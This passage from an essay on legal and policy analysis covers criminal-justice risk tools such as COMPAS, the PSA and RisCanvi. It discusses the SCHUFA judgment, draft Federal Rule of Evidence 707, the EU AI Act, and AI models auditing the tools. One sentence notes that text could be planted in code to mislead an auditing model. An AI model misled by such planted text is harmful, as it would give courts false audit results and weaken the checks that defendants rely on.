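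The second condition would cause difficulty for some tools. A computer calculates the final RisCanvi rating, but prison staff first rate 43 items, some of which call for an opinion about the prisoner, so a government could argue that the rating is not solely automated. That argument would be weaker for a tool that takes everything from official records. Accepting it would also, oddly, give a prisoner less protection when the tool relied on an officer's contestable opinion than when it relied on his age and convictions.

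If a court did accept the analogy, defendants would know better whom they can ask for an explanation. The Catalan defence lawyer who asked several times how staff had reached a RisCanvi result might have a claim against the prison service, even though a judge made the final decision about leave. The prison service could no longer answer that it had only supplied a report. The law often authorises such tools, so defendants would probably gain better safeguards rather than a ban.

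A law may not satisfy the exception just by authorising the use of a score, though. The German court doubted that Germany's law on credit scores did so, because it regulated how businesses used a score but not how SCHUFA produced it. Similarly, a statute that only requires judges to consider a risk assessment does not specify who may choose its cut-offs or what evidence they need.

The hardest question is what "draws strongly" means for a judge. The CJEU did not define it. The phrase came from the German court's question, and the judges also wrote that the score played "a determining role". "Almost all cases" is the nearest thing in the judgment to a measurement, and it produces very different answers for the tools described so far:

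| Who receives the score | What they do with it | Do they draw strongly on it? |
|---|---|---|
| German banks, from SCHUFA | Refuse the loan in almost all cases if the score is too low | Yes |
| Spanish police, from VioGén | Keep the risk band in about 95 per cent of assessments, and may only raise it | Probably, when they assign police protection |
| Bail judges in Dane County, from the PSA | Impose cash bail in 51.6 per cent of the cases where the tool recommends it | No |
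| Sentencing judges in Pennsylvania, from the state's sentencing tool | Mostly do not consult it | No |

The test sensibly covers only people with bad scores. A bank may refuse people with good scores for other reasons, such as low income, but that does not help someone rejected because of a poor score. A court could likewise draw strongly on high risk ratings while paying little attention to low ones, and averaging the ratings' influence across all defendants would hide this difference.

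Even so, the test measures how often a bank's decisions agree with the score, not how much the score influences them. It treats two banks alike even if staff at one would have refused most of the same applicants without the score, because they could see the unpaid debts, and staff at the other would have refused only a few. That may be reasonable in data protection law, which aims to give applicants an explanation, but agreement alone does not show that a court has lost its function.

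To prove more, a defendant would have to show what the court would have done without the score. An experiment that withholds scores at random can show this. In Dane County, when the tool recommended cash bail, showing judges the recommendation raised their use of cash bail by about 8 percentage points. That figure is a better measure of how much they relied on the tool than the 51.6 per cent in the table. But few defendants can obtain such figures, and an appeal court has to decide a single case.

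A judge's own statement is sometimes enough to show that a risk score affected a sentence. Paul Zilly's judge said that without COMPAS he would probably have given Zilly six months less. Loomis's judge said that the score had made no difference, which is harder to test. A rule that relies on such statements also gives judges a reason not to be candid.

The most useful evidence in a single case may be a mistake that the judge would have caught if she had checked. Suppose that, as in the mock files described earlier, a report counts another man's convictions as the defendant's. The defendant's lawyer points to the correct record, but the judge detains him anyway because of his "previous convictions". She might have been just as careless without the software. But an appeal court could establish, without seeing the formula, that the error came from the report and that neither the record nor the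 lawyer's objection changed the result.

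## What would give a court the means to check

A lawyer needs only the criminal record to show that a report has counted another man's convictions against her client. To show that a validation study is too small, or that software misapplies its own formula, she needs data, an expert and money. Judges usually lack these too. Reformers have proposed several ways to supply them:

| Proposal | What a court could then check | Premise it weakens | Main cost |
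|---|---|---|---|
| Defence access under a protective order | Validation, error rates, software | The court cannot check the answer | An expert's fee, perhaps in every case |
| An expert appointed by the court | Validation, error rates, software | The court cannot check the answer | Another person to whom the judge may defer |
| Independent validation before use | Outcome, validation, error rates | The court cannot check the answer | Delay, and records of what people later did |
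| A model simple enough to read | Facts, software | The court cannot check the answer | Perhaps some accuracy |
| Explanations printed with the score | Facts | The court cannot check the answer | Judges may misread them |
| Control by the judiciary | Outcome, cut-off | Another body fixed the questions, weights and cut-offs | Judges' time, and courts reviewing their own tool |
| An audit by AI | Software, error rates, part of the validation | The court cannot check the answer | Dependence on another vendor |

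Of the proposals, only judicial control changes who makes the choices built into a tool. Under any of them, a judge who is able to check a score could still follow it without checking it.

### Code and data under a protective order

*Flores v Stanford* showed that a court can make the owner of COMPAS open its models to named experts under a protective order. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Wexler argues for such orders in criminal cases partly on the ground that trade secret law exists to help owners share information under controls. A narrow order therefore fits that purpose.

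The defence should ask for more than the code. An expert needs records of the people the tool has scored and of what they did afterwards, so that she can work out the error rates. She also needs whatever the developers wrote down when they chose the cut-off, so that she can assess it.

Money and time are the main obstacles. Say an expert charges $20,000 to examine a tool, and defendants contest its scores in 1,000 cases a year. If each defendant had to commission a new examination, the total cost would be $20 million, so hardly any would do it. If the court let the first expert publish the tool's error rates and any faults she found, while keeping the formula secret, the other 999 defendants could use her findings for free. Even then, the first examination would take far longer than a bail hearing.

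### An expert who works for the court

American federal judges can appoint their own expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. This helps defendants who cannot afford one, and it removes the worry that an expert is slanting her testimony towards the side that pays her. But if *Epistemic Exceptionalism* is right, few judges will think they need an expert.

English civil courts can also sit with an assessor, a specialist who advises the judge. The parties cannot cross-examine an assessor, which is a serious drawback here. A judge who accepts an assessor's opinion of a validation study without question is still deferring to someone the defendant cannot challenge. An expert who writes a report and answers both sides' questions is safer. The court could appoint one expert per tool rather than per case, and use the report until the vendor updates the software.

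### Testing a tool before anyone uses it

The case for gatekeeping is that a judge is badly placed to guard against a bad tool, though courts often treat her as the last safeguard, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court did in *Loomis*. If a tool predicts worse than judges do without it, she cannot tell from the report which scores are wrong, and giving every score a little less weight will not correct them. If it predicts better, she will usually do harm by overruling it. Either way, the most important decision is the earlier one about whether to use the tool at all. Green's proposal that agencies justify a tool before adopting it rests on similar reasoning.

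This argument works for faults in the formula, which affect everyone, but not for mistakes about one person. A tool that passes every test may still score a defendant on another man's convictions, and no advance study can catch that. A few judges also outperformed the algorithm in the research on pretrial decisions described earlier, apparently because they used information it lacked. Gatekeeping can therefore relieve the judge of the technical checks, but she still has to check the facts of the case.

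Testers don't necessarily need the source code. In *Commonwealth v Foley*, a Pennsylvania appeals court accepted results from the DNA program TrueAllele, although the defence could not see its code, because scientists can test the program's reliability without it. A laboratory can mix DNA from known people and see whether the program identifies them. For a risk tool, testers can score people who left prison some years ago, using only what officials knew at the time, and then check who reoffended.

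The number of people they need depends on how precise the answer must be. For a margin of error d, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, the number is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share they are trying to measure. In the invented prison where 21 per cent of flagged people reoffend, measuring that share to within 5 percentage points takes about 255 flagged people. The tool flags 34 per cent of prisoners there, so the study needs about 750 releases. That is easy for a large prison service. But if the court wants the same precision for a group that makes up 5 per cent of prisoners, the study needs about 15,000. A small jurisdiction may never have that many, and it would have to pool its records with others or admit that it does not know how well the tool works for that group.

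A stricter test would also look at which facts the tool uses. On this view, the state can fairly impose a burden on someone for other people's safety only if he had a reasonable chance to avoid it. A person can avoid another conviction but not his parents' separation, which the fullest version of COMPAS takes into account. A court should therefore, on this view, give a score based on such facts no weight, however accurate it is.

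Age is a difficulty because nobody chooses it either. Without the points for youth, the hypothetical car thief's PSA score for new arrests would fall from 5 to 4, which he might well think fair. But young defendants are rearrested more often, so the tool would predict less accurately, and some older defendants would lose the benefit of being compared with younger ones.

### Rule 707 and the hearings it would not reach

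In American federal courts, an expert whose testimony relies on software must satisfy Rule 702, which requires reliable methods. A party may avoid that rule by offering the software's output without an expert, or through a technician who only ran the program. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to apply the reliability requirement to such output too. The public could comment on the proposal from August 2025 to February 2026.

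The revised draft in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, would require the party offering the output to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the system applied those methods reliably to the case. This would ordinarily take an expert, but in exceptional circumstances other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. The other side would also have to receive notice in time to respond.

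A note to the draft lists questions for the judge:

- Do the training data represent the population in the case?
- Has anyone validated the system in similar circumstances?
- What records does it keep, and can someone reproduce or audit the output?
- Have independent evaluators examined it, and can the opponent get access?
- Has the opponent learned as much about how it works as a human expert would have to disclose?

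A judge who asked all of these questions would cover most of the checks on a risk score. But the note does not mention cut-offs, and its references to a "low rate of error" could mislead her when the event is rare, because even a tool that flags nobody will seldom be wrong.

The note advises courts to reject a system's result as evidence in most cases where nobody can explain how the system reached it. A court could still admit the result if an expert described how the developers trained the system and showed that it rarely errs. That is a sensible compromise for a model like Pennsylvania's random forest, as long as the expert reports the rates of both false positives and false negatives.

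Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. Furman reports that, among public commenters, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases, while a few others saw no problem to solve yet. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment until it had heard from technology experts. The committee above it also took no action in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

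The committee then scheduled an October symposium to consider, among other things, whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. It met in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes (Brinsa 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

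Adopting Rule 707 would do little for most people with a risk score. Under *Article XI. Miscellaneous Rules (Rules 1101-1103)*, the federal rules of evidence, except those on privilege, do not apply to sentencing, to granting or revoking probation, or to bail. American judges usually see risk scores in these hearings. State courts have their own rules, although many copy the federal ones. The draft may be more useful as a list of questions, since a bail judge can ask a prosecutor, without any new rule, whether anyone has validated the tool locally.

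### What the EU will require from December 2027

The EU's AI Act regulates tools before they reach a courtroom. Its high-risk category includes certain systems that police, prosecutors or prisons use to assess whether someone will offend or reoffend. It also includes systems that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case.

Developers of these systems will have to use sufficiently representative data, keep logs, and tell users how accurate the system is. They must design it so that its overseers can stay alert to automation bias. They must also explain the main design choices, and the reasons for them, in the technical documentation. That explanation ought to cover the choice of outcome and cut-off. In many cases, a person seriously affected by a decision will also be able to ask for an explanation of the system's part in it.

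Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system described here, so nobody can yet say how well they work.

The Act has several gaps. Developers of most justice tools may certify their own compliance, so the Act does not guarantee an independent audit. The documentation is mainly for regulators, and a defendant has no automatic right to a copy. As passed in 2024, the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. Some tools may fall outside the Act. Martínez and colleagues describe VioGén as classical statistics, not artificial intelligence. If they are right, Spain's Interior Ministry could argue that the Act does not require the ministry to document anything.

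### Models simple enough to read

Another answer is to stop using tools that need so much explaining. With a public points table like the PSA's, the defence can find a wrong input or a software fault without a court order, though the court still needs a validation study.

Vendors may reply that a simpler model predicts less accurately. Cynthia Rudin, the prisoners' expert in *Flores*, disagrees, and her view is plausible for tools that use only a short list of facts. A court could test this by asking the vendor to score the same released prisoners with its own model and with a public checklist, and report both sets of results.

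Suppose each model flags 340 of the 1,000 people leaving the invented prison. The secret model catches 72 of the 100 future reoffenders and the checklist catches 70, so the checklist misses two more reoffenders and produces two more false positives. Suppose also that 20 of the 1,000 files contain a mistake that puts someone in the wrong band, and that lawyers with a checklist find half of them. Ten people then get the band they should have had under the tool's own rules. A corrected band is not always a correct prediction, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But mistakes by busy officials filling in the forms could easily erase a small advantage found in a laboratory test.

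Publishing a table does not ensure that judges understand it. A judge who regularly used the PSA saw that a young defendant with no record had scored 2 for new criminal activity, and objected that the man faced only one charge. The score predicts future arrests and does not depend on the number of current charges. The remark comes from interviews in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022), a study of whether explanations help.

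### Eight judges and a hypothetical defendant

The explanations in the study were counterfactual, meaning that they showed how a small change to the facts would change the tool's recommendation. If x stands for the defendant's real facts and f for the tool, the task is to find the altered facts x′ that

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

where y′ is a different recommendation and d measures how much has changed. For the invented car thief in Boone County, one such x′ is the same man aged 23, who would drop from the top level of supervision to the next. A judge who learned this might wonder whether a birthday should matter so much.

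Eight sitting state judges took part. They had an average of 16 years on the bench, and all worked in districts that used the PSA. They talked through invented cases, modelled on real ones from Iowa, in video calls of about an hour. Each judge first decided on release with the PSA report and the grid's recommendation, then saw the counterfactuals and could change the decision.

At first the judges thought the hypothetical changes were real. One thought that a man with two missed hearings now had only one. Others asked what the new pending charge was, or could not understand how the same man had become both more and less risky. After the researchers explained, the judges ignored the counterfactuals. One asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?"

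After four judges had reacted in this way, Yacoby and colleagues gave the other four a live presentation with examples of how to use the information. Nearly all of them could then explain what a counterfactual was, but they still ignored the information, so poor instructions do not seem to have been the cause. The researchers suspect that legal training is partly responsible. Lawyers learn to ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, not how a program's output would have changed if the defendant's past had been different.

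Confusing the two could lead a judge to detain someone for a conviction that exists only in the explanation. But the judges' eventual reaction was understandable, because the man in front of them had not changed, and the counterfactual was evidence about the tool, which nobody had asked them to assess. One judge did see a use for such evidence. If changing a single fact moved the recommendation several steps, this judge would start to doubt "the underlying math" and ask somebody to explain it. If the recommendation was sensitive to a factor, the same judge might also ask about that factor in court, for example why the defendant had missed an old hearing.

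Eight volunteers cannot represent American judges, and the PSA is so simple that an explanation adds little to its published table. Still, the result suggests that counterfactuals should go to people whose job is to find fault with a tool. A defence lawyer could use one to show that the recommendation would have been different without a disputed missed hearing. The local team that writes the grid could use thousands of them to find cut-offs where too much depends on one fact.

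In the interviews, one judge said they never looked at the recommendations in court. Another said trainers had asked judges to follow the recommendations so that researchers could evaluate the PSA, and that they often did so even when a recommendation seemed too demanding. That request conflicts with the official position that judges are free to depart from the recommendations. If such requests are common, better access to the tool will not restore judges' independent judgement, because they already have a reason to set aside what they find.

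### Putting judges in charge

If the judiciary commissioned the tool, chose the outcome it predicts and set the cut-offs, no other body would have made those choices. The U.S. Supreme Court found it relevant in *Mistretta* that the sentencing commission sat within the judicial branch. Judges can also explain a cut-off they chose in public, but often cannot explain one taken from a vendor's manual.

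Running a whole tool would be expensive, and the courts would need statisticians and records that the police and prisons hold. A defendant who challenged the tool would have to persuade a judge that the judge's own colleagues, or perhaps superiors, had made a mistake. Judges may also ignore a tool even if an official body built it. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission built one that most judges never consulted.

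Setting only the cut-off would be much less work for the court. The prison service could go on calculating scores and give the court a table of how many people each possible cut-off would rightly and wrongly flag. The judges would discuss the table, hear from prosecutors and defence lawyers, and publish their choice with reasons. They would have to state how many people who would not reoffend they were willing to flag to identify one more reoffender. Police could keep a different cut-off for allocating patrols. This arrangement would almost completely answer the narrow version of the transfer argument.

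Some judiciaries are setting up bodies that could take on such work. On 24 November 2026 the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced a standing committee on AI with 18 members, including judges, practising lawyers and people from technology companies. The committee will recommend training, oversight and governance measures for the use of AI within the judicial system. The announcement does not mention risk scores, so the court would have to decide that the committee's work also covers tools built by other agencies.

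### Using AI to audit the tool

Much of what makes an audit expensive is ordinary programming and statistics, which capable AI models can now do quickly and cheaply. A court that had obtained a tool's code, manual and records could set a model three jobs:

1. Write a second version of the tool from the manual alone, run both versions on invented people, and list every case in which the scores differ. The PSA has so few factors that a program can go through all the combinations. A test of this kind would very likely have exposed the swapped formulas in OxRec.
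2. Recalculate the error rates from the records, for each risk band, cut-off and group of prisoners.
3. Read the code for anything the manual leaves out, like the undisclosed function that experts found in New York's DNA software.

The audit would still depend on access, and it could not produce reoffending records that nobody had kept or settle which errors are acceptable.

Confidentiality is a practical obstacle, because an expert under a protective order cannot simply paste a vendor's code into a commercial chatbot. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin and Ho 2026) proposes a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, for testing the most advanced models. Courts could also run audits there, keeping the code and the prisoners' records inside it.

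One objection is that the court has only exchanged one vendor for another. A judge who cannot check COMPAS probably cannot check the AI model that examined it either. The model's developer may have business ties with COMPAS's owner, and may update the model without telling her. Someone could also plant text in the code to mislead the model. If she accepts the audit as uncritically as she accepted the score, she is no more independent than before.

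The objection is weaker when the audit finds a fault. A model might need to search thousands of lines of code to discover that the software counts a dismissed charge as a conviction, but a lawyer can then confirm the fault by entering an invented defendant with a dismissed charge and looking at the result. Nobody can similarly test, on the day of the hearing, a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

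"No errors found" is harder to trust, because the judge cannot tell whether the tool is sound or the audit was careless. Using several auditors helps if they are independent. Three models that each miss a fifth of all faults would together miss fewer than one in a hundred if their oversights were unrelated. If they learned from the same material and tend to miss the same faults, they could still together miss close to a fifth. Courts should therefore choose models from different companies and include a human expert, who can also answer questions in court. Under the revised draft of Rule 707, a party who offered an AI audit at trial would ordinarily need such an expert.

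Courts can also measure how well an auditing model finds faults. Before the real audit, a statistician plants 50 faults in copies of the software, such as a reversed sign or a cut-off that is one point too low, and counts how many the model finds. The court then publishes that count and the number of false alarms. If the model found 45 of the 50, the judge knows roughly how far to trust a report that finds no faults, at least for faults of the kinds planted. The statistician has to devise new faults each time, because later models may have learned the published ones.

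Some dependence on a vendor remains, but it is easier to escape, because a court that distrusts one auditor can give the same files to another.
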